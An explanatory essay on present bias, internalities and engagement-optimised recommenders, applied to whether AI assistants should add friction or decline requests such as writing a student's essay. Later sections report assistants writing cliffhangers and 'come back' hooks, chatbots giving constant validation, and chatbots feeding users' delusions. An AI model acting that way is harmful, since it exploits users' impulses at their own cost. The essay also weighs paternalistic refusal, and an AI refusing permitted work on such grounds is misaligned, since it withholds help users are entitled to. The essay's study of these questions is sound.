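# Present bias, internalities and when AI assistants should resist user engagement

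## What present bias and internalities are

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads people to drop their plans when the time comes to carry them out. An internality is a cost or benefit of a person's choice that falls on her later self and that she underweights when choosing. Both ideas come from economics and psychology, and they matter for AI assistants because an assistant can immediately supply much that a person would otherwise have to work for.

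A student has an essay due tomorrow morning. Yesterday she meant to write it herself, but tonight she is inclined to ask an assistant to write it so she can have the evening free. Whether the assistant serves her by writing the essay depends on which of these two attitudes deserves more weight, and discussing that precisely requires a model of how the two differ.

### The beta-delta model

The textbook account of patience, exponential discounting, shrinks a future benefit by the same proportion for every period of delay. Under it plans hold: if a sacrifice looks worthwhile from a distance, it still looks worthwhile up close. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, wanted to describe people whose plans do not hold. He took a formula that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 for the way one generation values the next, and applied it to a single person whose successive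 selves disagree. Two years later O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, used the same formula to study procrastination and its opposite, giving in too soon, and coined the term "present-biased preferences". The formula is

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The subscript t numbers the periods, which may be days. Lowercase uₜ is the utility (pleasure or pain) the person feels in period t. Capital Uₜ is the value she places, in period t, on all her present and future utility. Delta (δ), the long-run discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and applies once for each period of delay. Beta (β) also lies between 0 and 1, but it applies only once to all future utility, however near or far. If β equals 1, there is no present bias and the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

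A low δ would also make a person impatient, but it can't explain noticeable impatience over a day without implying extreme impatience over a year. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) shows this with a calculation. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares just 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow must value a year from now at 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, of today. Nobody discounts next year that heavily, so the impatience has to come from something special about the present, which β represents. Over short periods, δ is so close to 1 that economists often set it to exactly 1, as the essay example does.

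Suppose that the free evening is worth 10 to the student and that delegating costs her 14 later on, because she goes into the examination without the practice. Both figures measure the difference from writing the essay herself, which counts as zero. Let β be 0.6, the value Laibson used in 1997 to draw his discount curve (estimates from behaviour vary widely). Tonight the evening is immediate and the cost is not:

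10 − 0.6 × 14 = 10 − 8.4 = +1.6

So she delegates. A day earlier both the evening and the cost lay in the future, and β shrank them alike:

0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4

She would have refused, though neither the essay nor the examination has changed since. Impatience alone could not produce this reversal. If she discounted exponentially with a daily factor of 0.6, and the cost fell one day after the free evening, delegating would be worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = +1.6 tonight and 0.6 × 10 − 0.36 × 14 = +0.96 the day before, so she would favour it both times.

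The reversal also happens only within a certain range of values. With a later cost of 14, the student changes her mind only if the evening is worth more than 8.4 and less than 14. If it were worth 8, she would write the essay by either calculation. If it were worth 15, because a friend is in town for one night, she would delegate by either calculation, and present bias would not explain her choice.

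People do reverse themselves in roughly this way. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) recounts an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which 74 per cent of participants chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70 per cent chose chocolate for the same day. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman found something similar with films, where 66 per cent of people picked a lowbrow film for that night, 37 per cent for a week ahead and 29 per cent for two weeks ahead.

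### Internalities

In the essay example, the student counts 8.4 of the later cost of 14 and leaves out the other 5.6 (0.4 × 14), which is the internality. Subtracting it from tonight's +1.6 gives −4, the value of delegating with no present bias (10 − 14). The internality (5.6) therefore differs from both the full later cost (14) and the net harm she does herself (4). A developer who judged the assistant by engagement, meaning observed use such as messages sent or return visits, would record tonight's request as a success, because the request reflects the +1.6 but not the missing 5.6.

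The term "internality" goes back to *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993), which described it as a "within-person externality". An externality is an effect on somebody else that the person choosing has no reason to count, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. If the student's teacher grades on a curve, her delegated essay may impose an externality on classmates who wrote their own. The internality falls on the student herself, in May rather than tonight. Unlike the neighbours, who can complain to the factory, she will have no way in May to complain to her earlier self.

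Present bias is only one source of internalities. Herrnstein and colleagues listed three: a person may be unaware of a consequence, may know of it without understanding how to respond, or may give it less weight because it is delayed or obscure. Unawareness played a large part in a 1986 experiment that they review. Participants had ten minutes to earn money by pressing one of two keys, at two cents a press. The wait after pressing key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after pressing key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the participant had chosen key 1 in the last ten presses. Key 1 was therefore always the better choice for the next press, but relying on it reduced earnings over the whole session. Someone who pressed only key 1 earned 67 per cent of what they would have earned by pressing only key 2. None of the 17 participants found the best policy, and more than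 40 per cent of them pressed key 1 at least nine times in ten.

Nobody had told them how the waits worked, so ignorance could explain much of this, but probably not all of it. Herrnstein and colleagues explicitly told some participants in their own experiments how to earn the most, and this only partly solved the problem.

### Naive and sophisticated people

Economists call a person with present bias sophisticated if she foresees it and naive if she does not. A sophisticated student and a naive one would feel the same temptation tonight, but only the sophisticated one would have expected it the day before.

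A setting that stops the assistant from writing essays for 24 hours is a commitment device, a limit that a person sets in advance on her own later choices. Only sophisticated people ask for such limits. If the student could switch the setting on the day before and she is sophisticated, she would predict that without it she will delegate. She values that outcome at −2.4 at that point, so she would accept any nuisance smaller than 2.4 to switch the setting on. If she is naive, she predicts that tomorrow she will weigh the free evening against the full cost, get −4 and decide not to delegate. She therefore sees no need for the setting and would not make even one click to switch it on.

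The student may know that she is present-biased but still not ask for the limit, because she underestimates the bias. Suppose she thinks her β is 0.8 when it is really 0.6. She then expects to value delegating at 10 − 0.8 × 14 = −1.2, concludes that she will resist, and leaves the setting off. She asks for the limit only if she believes her β is below 10/14, or about 0.71.

Foresight does not always protect people either, as two examples from O'Donoghue and Rabin show. A cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday, then a good one, a great one and an excellent one on the next three, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. In the first example, a person with a β of one half must give up one Saturday to write a report. The naive person keeps postponing it, believing each time that she will write it the following week, and misses the excellent film. The sophisticated person foresees this and writes the report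 on the second Saturday. In the second example, the person has a coupon for a single film. The naive person plans to wait for the excellent film but gives in on the third Saturday and sees the great one. The sophisticated person does worse. She knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so she sees no point in waiting on the second, and therefore none in waiting on the first. She uses her coupon on the mediocre film. Putting off an essay is like putting off the report, but delegating it is like using the coupon, because the pleasure comes first. A student who is sure she will give in next week has less reason to hold out this week, and would benefit from a way to bind herself in advance.

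Yet few people seek that power. Laibson notes that hardly any products offer only self-restraint; his few examples include software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Colleges impose deadlines, quizzes and laptop bans that, in his experience, most students do not welcome. He also cites a classroom study by Fedyk in which students underestimated how late they would hand in an assignment but judged their classmates' lateness much more accurately. Naivety is one explanation for the weak demand. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, add others: a limit may work badly when circumstances change, it may be expensive to provide, and an employer or a school may already supply enough of them. So if a student has never asked her assistant for limits, its developer can infer very little about whether she would benefit from them.

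### What looks like present bias and is not

A student who delegates her essay need not be present-biased, since she may have a considered taste for leisure. If she values the free evening at 15 and the later harm at 14, she will delegate tonight, and she would have made the same choice if asked yesterday or last month. O'Donoghue and Rabin made the general point in 2015 using cigarettes, arguing that people smoke different amounts far more because of differences in tastes, prices and peer pressure than because of differences in present bias.

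She may also lack information. Suppose she has no present bias but thinks the later cost is 6, because she doesn't know that the examination consists of essays. She then values delegating at +4 on both days. This is also an internality under Herrnstein and colleagues' definition, since she ignores a consequence of her own act. Telling her about the essays would correct her estimate, whereas the present-biased student already knows about them.

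With habit formation, using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. After a term of delegating her essays, the student may find writing one so laborious that avoiding it is worth 16 to her, and she will then delegate even with a β of 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin list habit formation among the phenomena that researchers have mistaken for present bias. The two can also reinforce each other, because a present-biased person gives too little weight to the habit she is forming. Herrnstein and colleagues described this spiral in workaholics, whose long hours damage their home lives and so make the office more attractive by comparison.

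Asking the student a day ahead helps to separate these cases, since she should give the same answer the day before if the cause is a settled taste or settled ignorance. The test is imperfect because she may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning something new or falling ill. Ericson and Laibson therefore compare what a person wants now with what she earlier said she would want in exactly these circumstances. They also avoid the word "bias" for the broad class of behaviour in which people choose more impatiently for now than for later, because using it would assume that the behaviour is a mistake.

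A request for limits is not conclusive evidence either. Some people pay to remove an option they would have refused anyway, because refusing it is tiring. A shopper who buys ice cream in small tubs may be trying to keep herself from eating too much, or may naively believe that she will not want more tomorrow.

### The long-run standard

Whether tonight's choice is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it, and the model offers at least two: the student's preferences tonight and her preferences the day before. Economists usually use long-run preferences, meaning what a person would choose for herself in advance, when nothing is immediate. This means setting β to 1 in the formula. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a fictitious period zero in which the person has no decision to make and weights all later periods equally. By this standard, delegating the essay is worth 10 − 14 = −4, so the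 student is better off writing it.

The argument for using the long-run view as the standard is that it persists. Yesterday the student took that view of tonight, and tonight the student will take it of next week's essay, departing from it only when the enjoyment is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin add the condition that the person be fully informed, so that the standard does not endorse a plan based on a false belief about the examination. Economists still dispute the standard. Bernheim, for example, prefers to define welfare directly by what people choose.

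### Ways of resisting engagement

If the long-run standard is right about the student, the assistant has a reason to give up some immediate satisfaction or use for her later benefit. Resisting engagement in this sense covers much more than refusal. From mildest to strongest, an assistant can resist by:

1. Not prompting further use. It writes the essay and stops, without proposing a next task or a reason to come back tomorrow.
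2. Giving candid answers. If she asks whether delegating will hurt her, it says that she will probably miss the practice.
3. Offering a reminder or a question. Before it starts, it mentions that she had planned to write this one herself, or asks whether she still wants to.
4. Adding friction, a delay or extra step that makes use more costly without forbidding it. It writes the essay after ten minutes, or once she has typed an outline.
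5. Offering a different kind of help. It proposes to question her on her argument or comment on her draft instead of producing the text.
6. Declining. It does not write the essay.

A candid answer is enough for the uninformed student but does little for the present-biased one, who already knows the consequences and discounts them. Friction works on her because she feels it immediately. In the example, any nuisance that feels worse than 1.6 to her tonight is enough to change her decision. Small obstacles can have large effects. Ericson and Laibson report that about 40 per cent of American employees are in their employer's retirement savings plan after a year if they have to sign up, and about 90 per cent if the employer enrols them and lets them opt out. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from present bias, since inattention, confusion and the sense that the employer recommends the default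 probably all contribute.

However, friction and refusal apply to every student. The one with a friend in town, for whom the evening is worth 15, also has to wait or go without, and she loses more the further down the list the assistant goes. It also matters who chose the restraint. If a student set the limit herself the day before, an assistant that declines is following her instruction. Otherwise, declining for her own good is paternalism, and whether it is justified depends on how well the assistant can tell which student it is dealing with.

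## Models of systems that infer what users want from what they do

An assistant that needs to know which student it is dealing with might learn from her behaviour, as most digital services do. Recommender systems, the programs that pick the next post or video, predict what a person will click on or keep watching and rank items accordingly. They rely on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices reveal what they want. Present bias undermines this assumption, because the student who delegates her essay tonight would have chosen otherwise yesterday. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens to a platform that relies on the assumption anyway.

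"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" introduces the problem with a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of him. The host could conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, and she might be right. But he may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. If he had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been a safer guess. The host means well, but she sees only what the guest eats.

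The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it cannot observe their happiness, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of it. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that real companies also pursue profit, but they leave profit out to show that the problem would persist without it. Even a browser add-on that re-ranked a person's feed on her behalf would have the same problem if it learned only from her clicks.

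### How the model works

The user scrolls through a stream of items, and two parts of her mind compete over whether she goes on. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 looks ahead over the whole session, and the model treats its preferences as her real ones, much as the long-run standard does. Four quantities describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
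- W is the outside option, the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the span, the probability after each item that system 2 wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the "moreishness" (from a British word for food that is hard to stop eating), the probability that an item hooks system 1.

System 1 reacts faster than system 2. If an item hooks system 1, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she continues. The hook changes what she does only once she has had enough, because she would have continued anyway before then.

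A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. She sees the first item for certain, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which makes 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average. Each brings her v and uses up time worth W. The last of them hooks her with probability p, the next one does so again with probability p, and the unwanted part comes to p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items. Each of those brings her nothing and still costs W. Adding up the two parts gives

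Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If her expected utility would be negative, she does not visit, so her session length and utility are both zero. Otherwise, raising p while holding the other parameters fixed always lengthens the session and lowers her utility.

Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5. She then wants two items on average and gains 1 from each. With no moreishness (p = 0), the session lasts two items and her utility is 2. At p = 1/2 she also sees one unwanted item on average, so the session lasts three items and her utility drops to 1. At p = 2/3 she sees two unwanted items, so the session lasts four items and her utility is 0. If p rises any further, she stays away.

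A platform that tried increasingly moreish content would therefore see engagement climb from 2 to 3 to 4 and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the collapse to going "cold turkey", as when some of a service's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts. In this example, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off.

The user never ends up with negative utility, but only because the model assumes she is sophisticated, meaning that she correctly foresees how long she will stay. A naive user who believes that p is 1/2 when it is really 3/4 expects a utility of 1 from each visit but gets 2 − 3 = −1. She will keep coming back until she learns from experience, and the platform will count her five-item sessions as its best result so far.

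### When more engagement is good for the user

Gripping content is often also better. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + 2p, while W and q stay the same. The table compares this case with the one where v stays at 2.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Utility if v stays at 2 | Utility if v = 2 + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 |
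| 3/4 | 5 | she quits | 2 |
| about 0.84 | 7.4 | she quits | 0 |

When value rises with moreishness, utility peaks at p = 0.5. Up to that point, the better items more than make up for the time she loses at the end of the session. Beyond it, each step in p adds the same value as before but more unwanted items than the last step did. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.84, where sessions last more than seven items and her utility is zero.

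A platform that removed all moreishness to protect this user would cut her utility from 3 to 2, and one that maximised engagement would cut it to zero. So the best amount of engagement for her is somewhere in between.

Session data alone cannot show where raising p helps the user and where it harms them. The value v does not appear in the formula for session length, so sessions are the same length whether or not v rises with p. As p goes from 0 to 1/2, the platform records the same increase for both users, from two items to three, while one user's utility halves and the other's grows by half. Their records differ only past p = 2/3, when the user whose v stays at 2 quits.

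Engagement can also mislead when content is not moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the best content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. Their example of a long span is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Suppose p = 0, so the user does not act on impulse, and W = 1. A single video worth 4 gives her 3 and ends the session. A series with an average length of four videos, each worth 1.5, gives her only 2 in total, but the platform records four times as much engagement. She has no self-control problem, and would choose to watch each video if asked a day ahead.

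If no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement does little harm. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a limit on this harm. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, every item is worth between 1.9 and 2.1, and the best session for the user averages two items, a platform that maximises engagement leaves her worse off by at most about 0.5.

### Evidence beyond session length

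*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) argues that a platform could not work out what its users want from data alone, however much it had. Its example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and keeps it in check by buying only small bags. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones. More data would let it predict his eating more accurately, but what he eats and what he wants to eat would still be different things. To infer what he wants from what he eats, its designers need a theory of how the two are related, just as a submarine crew needs physics to calculate a distance from the echo of a sound.

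Some field evidence supports this. The same article recounts an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. The main feed ranked posts by friends of another race (in India, another religion) lower, even after the researchers accounted for how interested users said they were in the posts. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show this bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase it. The feed had apparently learned from reflexes that users did not endorse. Recommenders still largely work this way. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes systems that learn from clicks and views, and argues that these signals over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

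Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that would help:

- Surveys after each session. Among sufficiently long sessions, satisfaction rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q, because a very long session is probably the work of whichever is stronger.
- The number of visitors. If those who come stay longer but fewer people come, users with something better to do are probably giving up on the platform.
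- Reminders to take a break. A break hands control back to system 2. Someone who is still interested carries on, while someone who is merely hooked leaves, so many departures straight after a break point to high moreishness.

Break reminders are also a form of friction that sorts people to some extent, since they delay an interested user by a moment and may save a hooked one an hour. A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the model, the excess is p/(1 − p), so the platform can infer p from it. Driving the excess to zero would be a mistake, however, because users who never visit also have no excess, and in the example where value rises with moreishness, the user is best off with one unwanted item per session.

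### What it costs users to steer the system

The user in this model can only choose whether to use the platform. Real users also try to train their feeds, for instance by skipping a video they would enjoy so that they don't get more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this requires.

In Shirali's model, an algorithm repeatedly offers a user one of two kinds of item. Item b is more rewarding to her, but item a is more tempting and keeps her engaged for longer. System 2 decides only whether she starts an item, and system 1 decides how long she stays with it. The algorithm maximises the time she spends. It also serves people who prefer a, and at first it cannot distinguish them from her. One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but also likes a distracting singer. On a free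 evening she might want the singer, so her history is not enough to determine what she wants now.

She can steer the algorithm by refusing a. In the model one refusal is enough, because people who prefer a never refuse it, but she has to go without an item that she would have liked. Suppose that b gives her 10 and a gives her 8, and let γ be the factor by which she discounts each further interaction. Accepting a every time is worth 8/(1 − γ) to her. Refusing once gives her nothing now and 10 every time from then on, which is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of interactions that she takes into account. Writing r(a) and r(b) for the two rewards, the horizon must exceed

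r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

The horizon would have to exceed 10 if a were worth 9 to her, but only 2 if it were worth 5. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. A user who does not look far enough ahead accepts a every time and loses another 2 with each interaction. Shirali's users discount at a constant rate. Present bias would make steering even harder, because the loss from refusing is immediate and all the benefit comes later.

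How much she must give up also depends on what other users prefer. The requirement applies when a is popular enough to be the algorithm's best guess for a new user. If enough users are like her, the algorithm offers b from the start.

A "not interested" button can reduce what she gives up to signal her preference. Suppose that the effort of pressing it lowers her payoff by 1, and that a holds her attention twice as long as b does. She can now press the button whenever a appears and still accept it about half the time. If she accepted it more often, a would take up more of her time than b, and the algorithm would not switch. She gets 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 while she is signalling, compared with nothing when she refused a outright, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to (10 − 3)/(10 − 8) = 3.5. The button helps because she can signal what she wants without always refusing a. Shirali assumes that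 users know exactly how rewarding each item is to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. Neither is likely to be quite true, so steering a real system is probably harder than these figures suggest.

### An experiment with ideal preferences

A service could instead ask people what they would like to want and train on their answers. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tried this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people to rate posts about articles by how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The models trained on ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while those trained on actual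 preferences were more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each reacted to 42 posts and then received a recommendation for one of ten other articles. Khambatta and colleagues randomly assigned each person to receive the article they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or an arbitrary one. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than the arbitrary one on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. All measures except clicks and payment use a seven-point scale.

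| Measure | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

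The recommendations that drew more clicks left people feeling less well off, as the model of moreish content predicts. A company that looked only at clicks would have picked the service its users valued less. The experiment also shows that a system can learn ideal preferences from fairly ordinary data, since the models used people's ratings of how likely they were to read an article now or save it for later.

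The size of the benefit depends on the choice of articles, though. Khambatta and colleagues selected the ten partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them diverged. Among the people in the training data whose two recommendations differed, switching from the actual to the ideal article lowered actual preference by about 4 points on a 100-point scale and raised ideal preference by about 15. Few real choices are likely to offer so large a gain for so small a loss. Participants also read just one article, whether or not they had chosen it, and no money changed hands. The experiment cannot show whether people would stick with a feed based on their ideal preferences for months.

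Feeling better off is also a debatable measure. Someone who has just read about personal finance may report a benefit because she thinks she ought to have had one. An ideal preference is one that a person would like to have, and it may be more high-minded than what she would choose for herself a week ahead. The participants who got the article fitted to their actual preferences did enjoy it more. If enjoyment counts for its own sake, the recommendations fitted to ideal preferences had a real downside as well as a benefit.

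### From feeds to conversational assistants

People usually tell an assistant what they want. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which covers use up to mid-2025, three-quarters of conversations on the service concern practical guidance, information or writing. An assistant therefore has less need to infer goals from behaviour, and users can steer it with little effort. One of Shirali's examples is an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that charges for each call and so earns more from a long exchange. The engineer can ask for a short answer, which serves the same purpose as the "not interested" button if the system acts on the request.

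However, a stated request may not express a long-run preference. The student is already tempted when she types that she wants her essay written, so her request, however clear, is as biased as a click would be. An instruction she wrote the day before would be better evidence, but a feed offers few ways to give one.

Because an assistant's tasks usually end, a long conversation may also mean that something has gone wrong. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, together with the students' own accounts of what they wanted and whether they got it. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for single exchanges, and failed conversations had about twice as many user messages as successful ones (6.1 against 3.1). The sample is small, and the students chose which conversations to report.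 *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found a similar pattern in logs of programming conversations. Bug-fixing made up at most 15 per cent of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, but 71 per cent in those of 14 turns, and satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer. Those logs come from older models, and newer models may need fewer repairs.

In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, these are mostly cases of long span and low value, like the series of videos. The user's System 2 wants to continue because the user still lacks what they came for. A developer who rewarded an assistant for long conversations would be partly rewarding failure. But one who rewarded short conversations would penalise the assistant for helping a student work through her argument for an hour, so a conversation's length means little unless the developer also knows its purpose.

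A conversation also gives the user more chances to stop than a feed with autoplay, because it continues only when she writes something. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to services that make people choose the next item, and the choice interrupts system 1. The previews can re-engage it, and more previews make that more likely. If each of five previews independently has a one in ten chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Suggested follow-up questions under an assistant's answer could work in the same way.

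An assistant can write hooks into its answers, whereas a feed can only select from what others have made. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in assistants, lists several: holding back information to create a cliffhanger, leaving a topic open for next time, and hinting that the user has been away too long. An assistant therefore has a wider range of content to optimise over than a feed does, and can raise p without adding any value.

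The assumption that tasks end fails when people come for company or comfort. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which draws on interviews and focus groups about using chatbots for emotional support, argues that constant validation prolongs the problem a person came with. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people whose conversations had fed delusions, who are far from typical users. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Moreishness would produce this pattern, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already attached both write such messages and stay longer.

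The model's account of the harm is the part that applies least well to AI assistants. In a feed, the user loses time that she would rather have spent elsewhere, and the loss grows with the length of the session. The student who delegates her essay may send one message, get what she asked for and close the window, which is the shortest session the model allows. Even if the assistant were not moreish at all, missing the practice could still be an internality for her, and the developer could not detect it from the length of her sessions or from any rating she gave that night.

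## Calculating when holding back helps and when it harms

If a developer did know how large the student's internality was, deciding how hard the assistant should hold back would resemble a problem economists have studied, which is how much to tax unhealthy goods. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006), in *Optimal sin taxes*, dropped the standard theory's assumption that every consumer has complete self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, set out a simpler version using potato chips. A person should buy a bag if the pleasure exceeds the price plus the later harm to her health. With present bias, she buys if the pleasure exceeds β times that sum. A tax of the right size makes her buy exactly when she should.

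The same reasoning applies to the essay, where the internality was 5.6. If something made delegating feel 5.6 worse tonight, the student would value it at 10 − 8.4 − 5.6 = −4 and write the essay herself. The student with a friend in town would value it at 15 − 8.4 − 5.6 = +1 and still delegate. Each would do what she would have chosen a day ahead, without anyone having to find out which of them has a friend in town.

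People's internalities differ, but a tax is usually the same for everyone. In *Sin Taxes*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) summarize research on such taxes, including their 2019 work on soda. If a dollar counts equally whoever has it, they explain, the best tax equals the average internality of the people whose purchases it changes, plus the average harm those purchases do to others. Harm to buyers themselves counts only to the extent that they underestimate it. For sugary drinks, they estimate that the poorest American households overvalue each ounce by about 1.1 cents and the richest by about 0.8 cents. After allowing for public health costs and the tax's effect on inequality, they put the best tax at 1 to 2 cents an ounce.

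The average covers only people who respond to the tax. If a small tax leads ten people to stop buying, eight with an internality of 2 and two with none, the best tax is around 1.6, even if a thousand others who keep buying have no internality. The average over the whole population can therefore be a poor guide to the best tax. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (2009) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the best tax is higher than the average distortion that self-control problems cause.

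The example below applies these economists' work to AI assistants, which none of them was writing about. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A push that costs the user nothing

Say that the student would hand ten pieces of coursework a month to her assistant if nothing discouraged her. Let f be the strength of a push against use, measured by how much less worthwhile it makes each use seem, and let

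uses = 10 − 2f

A push of 1 removes the two uses she values least, and a push of 5 removes all ten. So her uses range in value from 5 down to 0, with an average of 2.5. These are the values she feels at the time, so they do not yet include the internality, g per use.

Some pushes add no cost to the uses that remain. The assistant might stop ending its answers with an offer to write the next section, for example. A push of this kind removes 2f uses and so spares her 2gf of harm. The uses she gives up were worth between 0 and f to her, or f/2 on average, so she loses 2f × f/2 = f². Her net gain is

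2gf − f²

With g = 1, she gains 1 from a push of 1, gains nothing from a push of 2, and loses 3 from a push of 3. A push of 1 removes only the uses worth less to her than the harm she was overlooking. A stronger push also removes uses worth more than that harm, and at a push of 2, losing them cancels the whole gain. In general, a push more than twice the true internality does net harm.

The same expression can be rearranged as g² − (f − g)². The best push is f = g, and any other push reduces the user's benefit by the square of the error. An error of 0.5 reduces it by 0.25, and an error of 2 reduces it by 4. Errors of the same size in either direction reduce the benefit equally, but a push that is too weak still leaves the user better off than no push, while one that is too strong can leave her worse off. So a developer who is unsure of g has some reason to aim low.

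This rule does not depend on how strongly people respond to a push. If each unit of f removed four uses instead of two, all the gains and losses would double, but the break-even point would still be 2g. The rule does depend on use falling in a straight line as the push gets stronger. If the line were curved, the break-even point would shift.

### Why friction is different

Friction discourages use by making it worse, and the user bears that cost every time she goes ahead anyway. With friction of strength f, each of the 10 − 2f remaining uses costs her f more than before. Subtracting this from the earlier gain gives

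2gf − f² − f(10 − 2f) = 2gf − 10f + f²

With g = 1 and f = 1, she loses 7 overall. She avoids harm of 2 and gives up uses worth 1, but she loses 1 on each of the eight delays she sits through.

| Strength (f) | Uses left | Net effect of a costless push (g = 1) | Net effect of friction (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +1 | −7 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −12 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | −15 |
| 5 | 0 | −15 | −15 |

A tax avoids this problem because the revenue can be returned, while ten minutes spent waiting cannot. In the potato chip model, the government returns the proceeds in equal shares. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people with perfect self-control can even come out ahead, since they buy fewer chips and so pay less in tax than they get back.

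The last row of the table, where no uses are left, amounts to blocking the assistant. Blocking spares the student 10g of harm but takes away all ten uses, worth 25 in total, so it helps her only if g exceeds 2.5, the average benefit per use. If g is 3, blocking leaves her better off by 5, while friction of 1 leaves her worse off by 3 because most uses remain and are delayed. In this example, either no friction or a complete block is always better than uniform friction of intermediate strength. A push of 3 that put no burden on her would be better than both, with a gain of 9.

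Real internalities are often too small to justify a ban. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky describe two experiments that tested whether shoppers buy wasteful incandescent light bulbs because they overlook electricity costs. Clear information about those costs shifted some demand towards efficient bulbs, but too little for a ban on incandescents to do more good than harm.

Evaluations that count only changes in behaviour leave out an intervention's costs to its recipients. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied reports that compare a household's energy use with that of others. The reports increased welfare in their sample, but the usual methods left out significant costs to recipients and may have overstated the gains by $620 million overall.

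The friction column probably overstates the harm from some kinds of delay. If a student makes tea while she waits, the delay harms her less than the prospect of it deterred her. Let k be the share of f that she actually bears. With g = 1 and f = 1, the net effect is 1 − 8k, so the friction helps if she bears less than an eighth of it. That condition is hard to satisfy when everyone faces the delay on every use.

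The condition is much easier to satisfy if the assistant adds friction only when present bias is likely. Suppose it adds an extra step only to tonight's essay, and completing the step makes the user 2 worse off. The student whose evening is worth 10 values delegating at 1.6, so the step deters her and she avoids an outcome worth −4. The student with a friend in town values delegating at 6.6, so she completes the step, delegates and is 2 worse off. The friction does net good if more than one in three of the students who meet it are like the first. An assistant might reach that proportion if it adds the step only when the user has said earlier that she meant to do the work herself, but probably not if it adds the step to every request. By this arithmetic, mild steering that burdens the user little or not at all is better for ordinary use.

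### When people differ

Now let half the users have g = 0 and the other half g = 2. The average is still 1, so the best uniform costless push is also 1. Each person in the first group loses 1, and each in the second gains 3.

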